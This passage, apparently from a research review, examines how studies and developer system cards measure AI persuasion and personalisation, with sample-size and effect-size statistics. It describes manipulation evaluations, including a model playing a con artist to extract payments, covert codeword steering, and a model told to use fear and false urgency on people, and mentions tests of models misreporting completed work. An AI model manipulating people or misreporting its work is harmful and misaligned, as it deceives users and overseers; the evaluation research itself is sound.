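Researchers could measure the influence of debriefing by postponing it until after the follow-up for a random half of participants. This is difficult to justify if the model has misinformed people. Automated fact-checking of the British conversations rated 19 per cent of the models' claims as inaccurate, and a delayed debriefing would leave people believing some of those inaccurate claims for another month. A compromise is to correct false claims immediately but explain the purpose of the experiment later.

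In experiments on personalisation, the debriefing must also be the same in both groups. If researchers tell only the personalised group that the model had information about them, resentment may lower that group's scores at the follow-up and make the personalisation effect seem to fade faster than it did. The British debriefing avoided this problem by not mentioning personal information.

An event during the interval that raises everyone's support for a policy by 5 points leaves the difference between the groups unchanged. But news can give the control group the arguments that the persuaded group has already heard. Suppose the persuaded group's average is 58 and the control group's is 50. If news coverage then raises only the control group's average, to 55, the effect falls from 8 points to 3 and retention is 38 per cent, even though no persuaded person has changed their mind. One of the ten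 issues in the first British conversation was whether to withdraw the VAT tax break for private schools, which the government did on 1 January 2025, while the study was running. Reporting both groups' average answers at each survey, as well as the difference between them, would show whether the persuaded group moved back or the control group caught up.

### One conversation and months of use

A follow-up after a single conversation cannot show what happens when someone talks to the same chatbot every week. Later conversations may renew an effect that would have faded, or they may add little because the person has already heard the best arguments. People may also learn to recognise the model's persuasive techniques and resist them.

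Even a simple forecast requires more than one follow-up, because a single later survey doesn't reveal how the effect fades. Suppose a conversation moves someone by 9 points and 3.6 points remain after a month. The effect may shrink to 40 per cent of its size every month, or it may fall to 3.6 points within days and then stay there. If the person has one such conversation a month and each is as persuasive as the first, these two patterns lead to very different totals straight after the sixth:

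- **Steady fading:** 9 + 3.6 + 1.4 + 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 14.9 points
- **A lasting remainder:** 9 + 5 × 3.6 = 27 points

A survey after one month would show the same retention in both cases. A second survey at two months would distinguish them, since 1.4 points would remain in the first case and 3.6 in the second. The assumption that every conversation is equally persuasive would still need a separate test.

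Participants in Study 1 of the British research had two conversations on different issues, and GPT-4o was about as persuasive in the second (8.99 points) as in the first (8.80). One attempt at persuasion didn't seem to make people resist the next. However, the first conversation drew on ten issues and the second on a much wider set, so some resistance could have been hidden if people were easier to persuade on the second set. Some people also took part in more than one of the three studies, which ran between December 2024 and May 2025. Comparing these people with newcomers might show whether experience makes people harder to persuade, though those who disliked arguing with an AI may not have come back.

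Results from the first session can also be misleading. If Google DeepMind's five-day experiment on advice had ended after one day, the researchers would have missed that the survey group later caught up with the control group.

A persuasion experiment could combine repeated sessions with a follow-up. It would randomly assign people to one conversation or several, with or without personal information, and survey everyone on the same later date. The gap between the last conversation and the survey should be the same for every group. Otherwise, people who had several conversations might seem more persuaded only because their last one was more recent.

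## Choosing a sample size and reporting the size of the effect

Before an experiment begins, researchers can calculate how many people they need to detect an effect of a given size. Detecting an effect of personalisation often requires far more people than they can afford to recruit, especially if they also want to know whether the effect lasts.

### How many people an experiment needs

For two groups of equal size and an outcome on a numerical scale, the usual formula is

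*n* = 15.7 × *SD*² / *difference*²

Here *n* is the number of people in each group, and the difference is the smallest true effect the researchers want to be able to detect. *SD* is the residual standard deviation, the spread in people's final answers that remains after adjusting for their first answers. The number 15.7 comes from two conventions. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05 in a two-sided test, which allows for an effect in either direction. They also want an 80 per cent chance (the power of the test) of a significant result if the effect is real. These correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors, and 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² is 15.7.

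The table assumes a residual standard deviation of 15 points on a scale of 0 to 100.

| True difference | What it corresponds to | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | Over half the persuasive effect of a generic conversation | 140 |
| 1 point | – | 3,500 |
| 0.43 points | The personalisation effect in the British studies | 19,000 |
| 0.17 points | The same effect if 40 per cent of it survives to a follow-up | 119,000 |

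Halving the difference that an experiment is meant to detect quadruples the number of people it needs. At £2.50 a session, two groups of 19,000 would cost £95,000 in participants' fees. The follow-up would need 238,000 people to answer the later survey, and if a third of participants dropped out before then, the experiment would have to start with about 357,000. The three British studies together included 42,357 different people.

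The assumed standard deviation of 15 points is close to what Hackenburg and colleagues observed. Their estimate of the difference between conversations with GPT-4.5 and static messages had a standard error of 0.54 points, based on about 3,550 people. If the two groups were equally large, the residual standard deviation was 0.54 × √3,550 / 2, or about 16 points. If they were unequal, it was smaller. The confidence interval for the personalisation estimate implies a standard error of 0.107, which also gives a standard deviation of about 16 with about 91,000 persuasive conversations split evenly. Using 16 instead of 15 raises the sample needed to detect an effect of 0.43 points from 19,000 to about 22,000 per group.

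Other designs may have much more spread. Suppose people's final answers have a standard deviation of 25 points and a correlation of 0.8 with their first answers. Adjusting for the first answers reduces the standard deviation to 25 × √(1 − 0.8²), or 15 points. Without first answers, it stays at 25 points and researchers need 2.8 times as many people.

Yes-or-no outcomes require even larger samples. If about half of participants sign a petition, the standard deviation is 50 percentage points, and detecting a 1-point difference in the signing rate takes about 39,000 people per group. An experiment that measures behaviour therefore needs either a very large sample or a reason to expect a larger effect than the attitude studies found.

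An experiment can need fewer people if each person has one personalised and one generic conversation, on different issues and in random order. To detect a difference of 0.43 points, 19,000 people in total would then be enough, instead of 38,000. They would still have 38,000 conversations, and the first conversation might affect how they respond to the second.

Researchers who mainly want a precise estimate can start from the margin of error instead. With a standard deviation of 15, about 6,900 people per group give a margin of half a point either way. That is enough to rule out a gain of several points, but not to distinguish a gain of 0.43 from zero.

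### Why small studies exaggerate

With 150 people per group, a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 4.9 points. If the true difference is 0.43 points, the study will usually find nothing significant. When it does find a significant difference, the estimate will be much too large. With a sample this small, the standard error is 1.73 points, so an estimate has to reach 1.96 × 1.73, or 3.4 points, to be significant, which is nearly eight times the true difference.

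The table shows what happens with larger groups if the true effect is 0.43 points and the standard deviation is 15.

| People per group | Smallest significant estimate | Chance of a significant result | Average significant gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 3.4 | 6% | 4.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 10% | 1.6 |
| 5,000 | 0.59 | 30% | 0.78 |
| 19,000 | 0.30 | 80% | 0.48 |

With 150 people per group, about a quarter of the significant results would even have the wrong sign and suggest that personalisation does harm.

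Selective publication can exaggerate an effect even when no one is dishonest or makes a mistake. If 100 teams each ran an experiment with 150 people per group and only those with significant gains published, readers would see about four papers, with an average effect of around 4 points. They would overestimate the effect because they wouldn't see the results from the other roughly 96 teams.

The trip advertisements that Matz and colleagues tested may be an example. Personalisation raised ratings by 0.31 standard deviations in a sample of 297. If half the participants saw each version first, an effect had to reach about 0.23 standard deviations to be significant. The true effect may well be 0.31, but if it were 0.1, any significant gain in this study would have been an overestimate. Repeating the test with a few thousand people would distinguish between these two possibilities for that advertisement.

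Researchers planning to repeat a study can more safely base their sample size on the smallest effect that would change somebody's decision, such as whether a campaign should pay for personal data. They shouldn't use the first study's estimate, because if the true effect is half as large, they will recruit only a quarter of the people they need.

### Sampling issues and messages

The formula accounts only for the possibility that another sample of people might have responded differently. The same people might also have responded differently to another issue. In the experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts, which covered four issues, tailoring helped by 1.65 points on digital privacy and hurt by 4.65 on sanctions against China. The average effect is fairly precise for those four issues. But if they are treated as a random sample of political issues, the unweighted average is −1.6 points, with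 a confidence interval from about −5.9 to +2.7. Recruiting more people would narrow that interval only a little, because much of its width may come from having only four issues.

If *τ* is the standard deviation of the true personalisation effect across issues, *k* the number of issues and *n* the number of people per group, then the standard error is

√(*τ*² / *k* + 2 × *SD*² / *n*)

More people shrink only the second term. Suppose the personalisation effect varies between issues with a standard deviation of 1 point, and each group has 19,000 people:

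| Number of issues | 95% margin of error (points) |
|---|---|
| 4 | ±1.03 |
| 10 | ±0.69 |
| 30 | ±0.47 |
| 100 | ±0.36 |
| 697 | ±0.31 |

With four issues, even a million people per group would leave a margin of about 1 point. The true margin would be wider than the one in the table, because four issues are too few to estimate reliably how much issues differ.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested whether a warning makes people harder to persuade, in two experiments with 3,208 participants. Without a warning, people moved an average of 8.42 points towards the model's position, with a confidence interval from 0.50 to 16.34. The interval is so wide because the change varied substantially across issues and between the two studies. If sampling people were the only source of uncertainty, 400 participants would be enough to estimate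 such a change to within about 1.5 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues reduced this problem by using 707 issue positions. For the first conversation in Study 1, they chose ten from YouGov polls, all with moderate public support and balanced between left and right. For the rest, they collected 611 topics from YouGov's website and had GPT-4o remove unsuitable ones, which left 384. They then listed 15 areas of British politics and had GPT-4o suggest six sub-topics for each and four positions on each sub-topic, 360 in all. After checking the combined list of 744 by hand, they kept 697. A result averaged over 697 positions is unlikely to depend on any one of them, although they are not a random sample of everything people argue about.

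Messages also vary in persuasiveness. Suppose the standard deviation across a model's messages on an issue is 1 point, and an experiment compares one personalised text with one generic text. Even if personalisation makes no difference, the gap between two such texts has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 points, so a 2-point advantage for either would not be unusual. With thousands of readers, that gap would also be highly statistically significant. Readers would have found one text more convincing, but perhaps because it had a better opening sentence.

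Having the model write a new text for every participant largely solves this problem, as long as it also does so in the generic group. The personalisation instructions still come from a single prompt, which another researcher might have worded better or worse. Experimenters can write several versions of these instructions, assign them at random, and check whether the effect depends on the wording.

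### Asking who is susceptible

An average effect of 0.43 points could mean that personalisation moves everybody slightly, or that it moves a tenth of people by 4.3 points and the rest not at all. The difference matters to a regulator who wants to protect a vulnerable group, but detecting it requires a far larger sample than estimating the average.

Suppose researchers want to compare the personalisation effect among people under 40 with the effect among older people, and each age group makes up half of the sample. Each effect rests on half the participants, which doubles its variance (the square of its standard error). Subtracting one effect from the other adds the two variances, so the variance of the difference is four times that of the overall effect. A difference between age groups as large as the average effect itself therefore takes four times as many people to detect:

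| What the researchers want to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| An average effect of 0.43 points | 19,000 |
| A difference of 0.43 points between two halves of the sample | 76,000 |
| A difference of 0.43 points between a tenth of the sample and the rest | 212,000 |
| A difference of 0.22 points between two halves of the sample | about 300,000 |

An effect concentrated in a small share of people would be easier to detect. If a tenth of people moved 4.3 points and the others not at all, the difference between them would be ten times larger, and about 2,100 people per group would be enough to detect it. But the researchers would have to know in advance which tenth to look at.

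Testing many subgroups raises the chance of a false positive. If personalisation works equally well on everyone and researchers test ten independent characteristics at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one significant difference is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. With 20 characteristics it is about 64 per cent. The single age difference in Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment therefore needs to be confirmed in a new sample before anyone concludes that older people are more susceptible to tailoring.

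Researchers can guard against false positives by requiring stronger evidence from each test. For ten tests, the simplest correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005, which raises the required sample size by about 70 per cent. Researchers can also choose one subgroup to test before collecting the data, or search for subgroups in half of the data and test the best candidate in the other half.

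Personalisation can help only if different messages work on different people, so Hackenburg and colleagues take their small average effect as indirect support for theories in which people respond to messages in much the same way. But the effect could also be small because the models couldn't tell which argument would suit each person, even if people differ greatly in what persuades them.

### One result in several sizes

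The 0.43-point personalisation effect looks very different depending on how a researcher expresses it. The lower rows of the table assume that final answers in the generic group follow a bell curve around 50 with a standard deviation of 25.

| Way of expressing the result | Figure |
|---|---|
| Points on a scale of 0 to 100 | 0.43 |
| Relative to the generic models' effect of 8.5 points | 5.1% more persuasive |
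| Relative to 9.4 points, the average over the conditions tested | 4.6% more persuasive |
| Standard deviations | 0.017 |
| Odds of ending above the midpoint | 2.8% higher |
| Extra people above the midpoint, per 1,000 conversations | 7 |
| Extra people above the midpoint, if 10 million people had a conversation | 69,000 |

All of these describe the same result. The last is the most alarming, but it depends on 10 million people agreeing to spend nine minutes with a chatbot. The relative gain is just over 5 per cent if the base is 8.5 points and just under 5 per cent if it is 9.4. The right base is 8.5, because the average of 9.4 includes personalised conversations.

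The size of a percentage gain is unclear without its base. A gain of 50 per cent could mean 5 extra points on an effect of 10 points, or half a point on an effect of 1. Similarly, how much a change in odds alters a rate depends on the starting rate. Raising the odds of signing by half takes a signing rate of 50 per cent to 60, but a rate of 2 per cent only to about 3.

Reporting the base of a percentage also lets readers check the arithmetic. In their preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues wrote that conversations with GPT-4o were 2.94 points, or 41 per cent, more persuasive than a static message, without giving the static message's effect. The version accepted by *Science* adds that this effect was 6.1 points. But 2.94 is 48 per cent of 6.1, not 41 per cent, and readers couldn't have found this mismatch from the preprint's sentence alone.

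Comparisons between percentages need the same care. The abstract of the accepted version reports gains of as much as 51 per cent from post-training and a smaller effect from personalisation. However, the 51 per cent is the largest gain, while the personalisation figure is an average. On average, using a reward model to select replies added 2.32 points to a base of 7.3 for the open models, or 32 per cent. For the commercial-style models it added 0.63 points to a base of 9.8, or 6 per cent, only slightly more than the 5 per cent for personalisation. The abstract's ranking is right for the open models, but a company that already uses a leading commercial model might gain about as much from personalisation as from a reward model of this kind.

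Relative figures can be reasonable when the base varies widely. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* divides the effect of each warning by the change among people who saw no warning, because that change differed so much between issues. It reports that warnings reduced persuasion by 48 per cent (confidence interval 37 to 60). A fixed number of points would make little sense for an issue on which people had barely changed their views. The paper also gives the average change without a warning, 8.42 points, so readers can calculate that the reduction is about 4 points on a typical issue.

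A misread relative figure can also influence later experiments. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* misread the odds from the debates with GPT-4 and planned to personalise the texts in all four conditions that used a persuasive model, while the control group would read neutral texts. This design can compare the models, but it can't show whether personalising the texts made any difference.

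### What to report

A reader can judge the size of a personalisation effect, and combine it with other results, if the researchers report:

- the average outcome, its standard deviation and the number of people in each group, before and after persuasion
- the personalisation effect in the units of the scale, with its confidence interval
- the generic model's persuasive effect, if there was a control group, as the base for any percentage
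- the smallest effect the study was designed to detect
- the number of issues and texts, and how much the effect varied between them
- every subgroup they tested, including those without a significant difference

The confidence interval matters most when a result isn't significant. A result reported as "no significant effect" could have an interval from −0.2 to 0.3 points, which rules out any gain worth having, or from −5 to 6 points, which rules out very little.

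### What meta-analyses can and cannot show

Several papers call the evidence on personalisation mixed. Noels and colleagues say this about microtargeting, and *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* lists studies with and without significant gains. But results would look mixed even if the true effect were the same 0.43 points in every study, because most small studies would miss it, a few would exaggerate it, and only the very largest would usually detect it. A count of significant results can also change after publication. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* lists the debate experiment as a positive result, but Salvi and colleagues have since withdrawn their claim that personal information produced a significant gain.

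A meta-analysis averages the estimates from different studies instead of counting results, usually giving more weight to the more precise estimates. No published meta-analysis appears to estimate how much personalisation changes the persuasiveness of language models. The closest ones compare models with humans.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* searched five databases for English-language papers up to 22 May 2025. Of the 199 records found, seven studies qualified, with 17,422 participants and 12 effect estimates. Each study had to compare model-written text directly with human-written text, show each version to different people, measure some form of persuasion and report enough statistics to calculate an effect. Only one of the seven, the debate experiment, explicitly personalised the model's arguments.

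That count is a poor measure of how often researchers have studied personalisation. An experiment that compares a personalised model with a generic one, but has no human persuader, fails the first requirement. The rules therefore exclude most of the experiments that could measure a personalisation effect, including the British studies and the one by Hackenburg and Margetts.

The average difference in persuasiveness between models and humans was *g* = 0.02 (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09), where *g* is the difference measured in standard deviations, with a small correction for sample size. Chance could not explain about 76 per cent of the variation between estimates (a share known as *I*²). An average near zero can therefore include some studies in which models were clearly more persuasive than humans and others in which they were clearly less so.

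The researchers tried to explain this variation by the model, the format and the subject, but 12 estimates are too few to do this reliably. When they looked at the model alone, they estimated that the GPT-3 family was 0.06 standard deviations less persuasive than the GPT-4 family, relative to humans. When they added format and subject, the estimate changed to 0.22 standard deviations more persuasive. They warn that the combined analysis, which estimated six coefficients from 12 data points, may fit chance patterns. Estimating the personalisation effect by comparing personalised studies with other studies would have the same problem.

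A later reanalysis shows how much depends on which studies qualify. Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSynthesis*, built a system of language-model agents that searches for studies, extracts their results and averages them. On nearly the same question it included eight studies and 20 estimates:

| | Manual analysis | Automated analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 7 | 8 |
| Estimates | 12 | 20 |
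| Average difference (*g*) | 0.02 (−0.05 to 0.09) | 0.14 (0.06 to 0.23) |
| Variation beyond chance (*I*²) | 76% | 88% |

Five studies appeared in both analyses. The system missed two, one because it couldn't obtain the full text, and added three. One of the three measured which messages people preferred rather than whether the messages persuaded them, and the lead researcher of the manual analysis judged it irrelevant. The system's question also allowed comparisons with any text not written by a language model, not only with human persuaders. The seven shared estimates had a correlation of 0.69 between the two analyses, so the analyses also differed in what they extracted from the same papers.

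Taherinezhad and colleagues describe the two averages as broadly similar because they differ by less than 0.20. That tolerance is too generous here, since one analysis finds no clear difference between models and humans and the other finds a significant advantage for models. It would be useless for personalisation, because an effect of 0.43 points is about 0.02 standard deviations, a tenth of the tolerance.

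In both analyses, small studies tended to give different results from large ones (*p* = 0.018 in the manual analysis and 0.006 in the automated one). Selective publication of exaggerated results could explain this, but so could differences in method between small and large studies. A further check in the manual analysis looked for gaps where unpublished studies should be and found none.

A meta-analysis of personalisation would need to include only studies with a generic baseline that uses the same model, task and format, which rules out those that compare only matched with mismatched messages. It should also average the results for static messages and conversations separately, since a generic chatbot can learn about people as they talk. Missing statistics would be an obstacle, as they were for the manual analysis, which lost four studies because their papers didn't report enough numbers.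 Writing to the researchers didn't recover any of them.

The average would also depend on how the studies are weighted. If the analysis assumes that every study estimates the same effect, the British estimate, with its standard error of 0.107, receives about 260 times the weight of a study with 150 people per group. If the analysis allows true effects to vary between studies with a standard deviation of 1 point, the ratio falls to about 4, and a handful of small studies, whose estimates may be exaggerated, can together outweigh the British estimate. The second assumption is more realistic for studies that differ so much in their profiles and outcomes. The analysis should report both averages, because a large gap between them would suggest that the result depends heavily on the small studies.

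## Judging the persuasion tests in developers' system cards

AI developers run their own persuasion tests and report many of them in system cards, documents that describe tests of a model and are usually published at its release. The questions from the earlier sections apply to these tests too. Readers also need to check who the audience was, because some developers have their model persuade another language model instead of a person.

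Four of the tests in the table come from OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024): ChangeMyView, a rating of paired arguments, MakeMePay and MakeMeSay. Earlier in 2024, OpenAI had studied how GPT-4o affected people's political opinions, and Anthropic had published *Measuring the persuasiveness of language models*. Google DeepMind ran the most extensive test. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, set out the methods behind the manipulation results in the model card for Gemini 3 Pro. (Akbulut also led Google DeepMind's five-day experiment on advice.)

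| Test | Audience | What the model knew about the audience in advance | Comparison | Outcome | Later survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's study | People | Nothing | Arguments by human writers | Change in agreement with a claim | None reported |
| GPT-4o opinion study | People | Nothing reported | Articles, recordings and conversations by humans | Political opinions | After a week, for the voice version |
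| ChangeMyView | People judging replies to somebody else | The other person's view and reasons | Replies by humans | Rating from 1 to 5 | None reported |
| Paired arguments | People | Nothing reported | Other OpenAI models | Choice of the more persuasive message | None reported |
| MakeMePay | GPT-4o | That it had received money | Other OpenAI models | Simulated payments | None |
| MakeMeSay | GPT-4o | Nothing reported | Other OpenAI models | Whether GPT-4o says a codeword | None |
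| Gemini 3 Pro study | 10,101 people | Nothing reported | Static cards arguing for one side | Beliefs, commitments and money | None reported |

None of the seven tests compared a model that had information about its audience with the same model without it. This is consistent with the claim that developers seldom test tailoring, though the table does not include all developers' tests.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests with people

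Anthropic asked people how much they agreed with a claim, showed them an argument for it written by a person or a Claude model, and then asked again. Arguments by Claude 3 Opus, the company's strongest model at the time, were about as persuasive as those by human writers. The test measured changes in attitude, but it used fixed texts that were not tailored to the reader.

OpenAI's study of GPT-4o covered articles, chats, recordings and spoken conversations. It is the only test in the table with a follow-up survey. When OpenAI questioned participants in the voice study again after a week, hardly any of the effect remained.

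ChangeMyView takes its name from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion with their reasons and invite others to argue against it. OpenAI gave its models existing posts and asked for persuasive replies. Human evaluators then read each post with either a model's reply or a persuasive reply from the forum, and rated how persuasive the reply was. OpenAI collected 3,000 ratings.

The models thus had a person's stated reasons, the kind of information that Costello and colleagues used against conspiracy theories. But the evaluators had not given those reasons themselves, so they could only judge how well a reply would work on somebody else. For example, one post in the card argues that guests should take off their shoes because shoes carry dirt. A reply about dirt might change the writer's mind, but not that of an evaluator who removes their shoes out of politeness.

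The test also had no generic baseline, because the models always had the full post. OpenAI could have created one by showing the models only the title for a random half of the posts. Even then, the ratings would measure perceived persuasiveness rather than whether anyone changed their view.

OpenAI reported the result as a percentile, meaning the probability that a randomly chosen model reply received a higher rating than a randomly chosen human reply. GPT-4o, o1 and two related models all scored between about 80 and 90 per cent, below the 95 per cent that OpenAI would have considered clearly superhuman. A percentile measures how often the model's replies are rated higher, but not by how much. If every human reply had an average rating of 3.4 and every model reply had one of 3.5, the model would reach the 100th percentile with a lead of a tenth of a point.

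In the paired-argument test, people read two short political messages as if on social media and chose the more persuasive one. OpenAI models wrote both messages from the same prompt, arguing for the same side. A version of o1 without safety training won 47.1 per cent of its comparisons with GPT-4o. OpenAI left out the version with safety training because it refused to write political persuasion. This design is useful for ranking a developer's models, but it cannot show whether either message would persuade anyone.

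### Tests on a simulated audience

In MakeMePay, the tested model plays a con artist and GPT-4o plays the victim. OpenAI instructs the con artist to manipulate someone who has been awarded money into making a payment, and tells GPT-4o that it has just received $100 and should use it rationally. OpenAI ran 1,000 conversations for each model and recorded how often GPT-4o paid and what share of the money it gave away.

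With safety training, o1 obtained a payment in 27 per cent of conversations, three percentage points more than without it. If the conversations are independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that difference runs from about −0.8 to 6.8 points, so chance could explain it. But o1 obtained a smaller share of the money with safety training, 4 per cent instead of 5.

Running many conversations with GPT-4o does little to show how far the result applies to other audiences, because it is like talking many times to one person who forgets each conversation. The conversations show precisely how GPT-4o responds to this game, but another model, or GPT-4o with different instructions, might respond very differently.

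MakeMeSay tests whether a model can get GPT-4o to say a codeword, such as "crate". The model wins if GPT-4o says the word before the model does and then cannot guess the codeword. The model has to steer the conversation while hiding its purpose, but it doesn't have to change GPT-4o's position on anything or get it to give anything up.

### Google DeepMind's study of manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting facts. They measured how often Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques and, separately, how often people changed their beliefs or behaviour.

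The researchers ran nine experiments, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the United Kingdom, the United States and India). Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read static cards, and the others talked to the model for at least five turns. Both the cards and the model favoured a side that the researchers had chosen.

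The conversations came in two versions, and the model had a hidden goal in both. Under explicit steering, the researchers also told it to use particular manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. Under non-explicit steering, they didn't tell it to manipulate, and they told it not to deceive people or invent information.

Participants then gave their view again and faced two decisions. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of $3, £3 or ₹180. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, then decided whether to consult an adviser and whether to invest a real bonus in the same way. In health, they chose between two supplements, then decided whether to consult an adviser and whether to give up some of their bonus for a trial supply. Participants learned only at the end that the charities, funds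 and supplements were fictitious.

The researchers measured two kinds of belief change. People who initially disagreed counted as changing sides if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. People who already agreed or were neutral counted as strengthening their belief if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. The table gives the share of participants with each outcome, calculated from the published counts.

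| Outcome | Static cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public policy** | | | |
| Strengthened belief | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Signed the petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| **Finance** | | | |
| Strengthened belief | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
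| Invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| **Health** | | | |
| Strengthened belief | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Paid for a supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model was clearly more effective than the cards in finance, somewhat more effective in public policy, and hardly more effective in health. Donations, requests for an adviser and payments for supplements did not differ significantly between conditions. The paper reports these results as odds ratios. Its figure of 4.76 for strengthened financial beliefs under explicit steering corresponds to the rise from 17 to 49 per cent in the table.

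The cards are a demanding control because they also argued for one side. The differences in the table therefore measure how much more persuasive the model was than a static presentation, not how persuasive it was compared with no persuasion. They also depend on how good the cards were. The health cards, which took the form of focus-group reviews, changed more minds than the cards on the other subjects. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, which the researchers think may be due to its safety training on medical topics.

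The petition result also needs care because the software always offered people a petition that matched their final view, and the researchers counted only signatures on the model's side. A model that changes more minds therefore gives more people the chance to sign the petition that counts. If everyone who started neutral or on the persuader's side ended on that side, about 69 per cent of the card group and 77 per cent of the explicit-steering group saw the relevant petition. If people in both groups had been equally willing to sign it, this difference alone would have produced about 4 of the nearly 7 points between the groups. The result shows more signatures for the model's side, but it is weaker evidence that the model made people more willing to act on their views.

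In the policy experiments, 30.3 per cent of the model's replies contained a manipulative technique under explicit steering, which instructed the model to manipulate, compared with 8.8 per cent under non-explicit steering. Yet the two conditions had similar effects on policy beliefs and behaviour. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the number of manipulative techniques is a poor guide to whether people change their minds. A language model counted the techniques, and it was correct on 95 per cent of clear cases but only 57 per cent of difficult ones, judged against human raters.

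The researchers also had the model talk to simulated participants, which offers a useful check on tests such as MakeMePay. The share of replies containing manipulative techniques was 64.5 per cent under explicit steering and 22.3 per cent under non-explicit steering, more than twice as high as with people. They attribute this to differences in how real and simulated participants interact. Another possible cause is that the researchers were free to use more adversarial instructions when no person would read the replies. Either way, the simulated conversations gave a poor estimate of how the model behaves towards people.

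Results from participants in India also differed significantly from those from participants in the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a system card based on participants in one country may poorly predict results in another.

The researchers describe no condition in which the model received data about the participant, and they leave highly personalised techniques to future work. The health experiments included a little personal information, because people chose whether to discuss sleep, digestion or inflammation according to their own concerns. But people who read cards also chose their topic, so this information did not vary between conditions. The model could also adapt to what people typed, as in most conversational experiments.

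Each policy condition had about 1,200 people, enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 6 percentage points in petition signing. Even with a tailored condition of the same size, the test would almost certainly have missed a personalisation effect as small as the one in the British studies.

### What developers' safety frameworks require

Whether a developer tests persuasion depends partly on its safety framework, the policy that determines which dangerous capabilities it measures before releasing a model. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI listed persuasion as one of four tracked risk categories, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. This is why the o1 system card has a section on persuasion, where OpenAI rated the model's risk as "medium".

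OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a risk category in April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement as its tracked categories. Persuasion is also missing from the five "research categories", which cover risks that OpenAI wants to understand better before it tracks them. It still appears indirectly in one of these, long-range autonomy, whose definition mentions successful social engineering, meaning tricking people into helping with an attack.

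The harm in a tracked category must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Persuasion fits some of these criteria badly because a shift of a few points in opinion is hard to link to harm on that scale, and opinions can shift back.

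According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), OpenAI would no longer specifically evaluate its models' persuasive capabilities. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the company would deal with persuasion in other ways, including its Model Spec (the rules for how its models should behave), restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. All three can limit harm, but none of them measures how persuasive a new model is.

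In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that persuasion was one of the best features of the old framework and that other developers' frameworks lacked it. Shyam Krishna, a researcher at RAND Europe, was more neutral, telling Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators.

Google, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, with a threshold for models that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The threshold depends on the size and consequences of the change, not on how the model causes it, so either a generic or a tailored test could provide evidence about whether a model meets it.

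The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess, and includes persuasion, deception and personalised targeting in its description of that risk. Akbulut and colleagues note that the Act and the code define manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. For instance, the Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only where these cause significant harm or are likely to.

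The code doesn't prescribe a particular experiment, so a signatory can choose a test that never varies what the model knows about people and therefore doesn't examine personalised targeting. OpenAI signed the code in 2025, so it has to assess manipulation even though its own framework no longer tracks persuasion.

### Newer cards from OpenAI

OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* was its first under the new framework. The company's more recent *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) contains no persuasion test in its sections on model safety, robustness and health. Those sections do include a test of emotional reliance, in which simulated users hold long conversations with the model, but it measures whether the model's replies comply with OpenAI's policies, not whether anyone's views or behaviour change. The card's deception tests likewise measure whether the model misreports its own work,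 for example by claiming to have completed a task when it hasn't.

One test in the same card shows that a developer can vary the information it gives a model about a user. OpenAI tested Astra on difficult conversations about self-harm and violence, then repeated the test with "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. A persuasion test could make the same comparison, using personal information instead of warning signs.

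### Why developers leave tailoring out

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have acknowledged that their persuasion tests leave out personalisation, but neither explains why in the documents discussed here. Some likely reasons follow from what they have said about related decisions, while others are guesses based on their circumstances.

OpenAI's framework commits it to measuring tracked capabilities for each major release. Once persuasion was no longer tracked, the company had no regular test to which it could add a tailored condition. This can't explain the earlier omission, though, because OpenAI didn't vary personal information while it tracked persuasion either.

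Release schedules are another likely reason. OpenAI says in its framework that it now releases models more often and therefore needs evaluations that can keep up. It relies on a growing set of automated tests, with occasional deeper studies. Developers can run MakeMePay on a new model without recruiting anybody, but to test tailoring on real people they have to recruit participants, collect information about them and wait for their answers.

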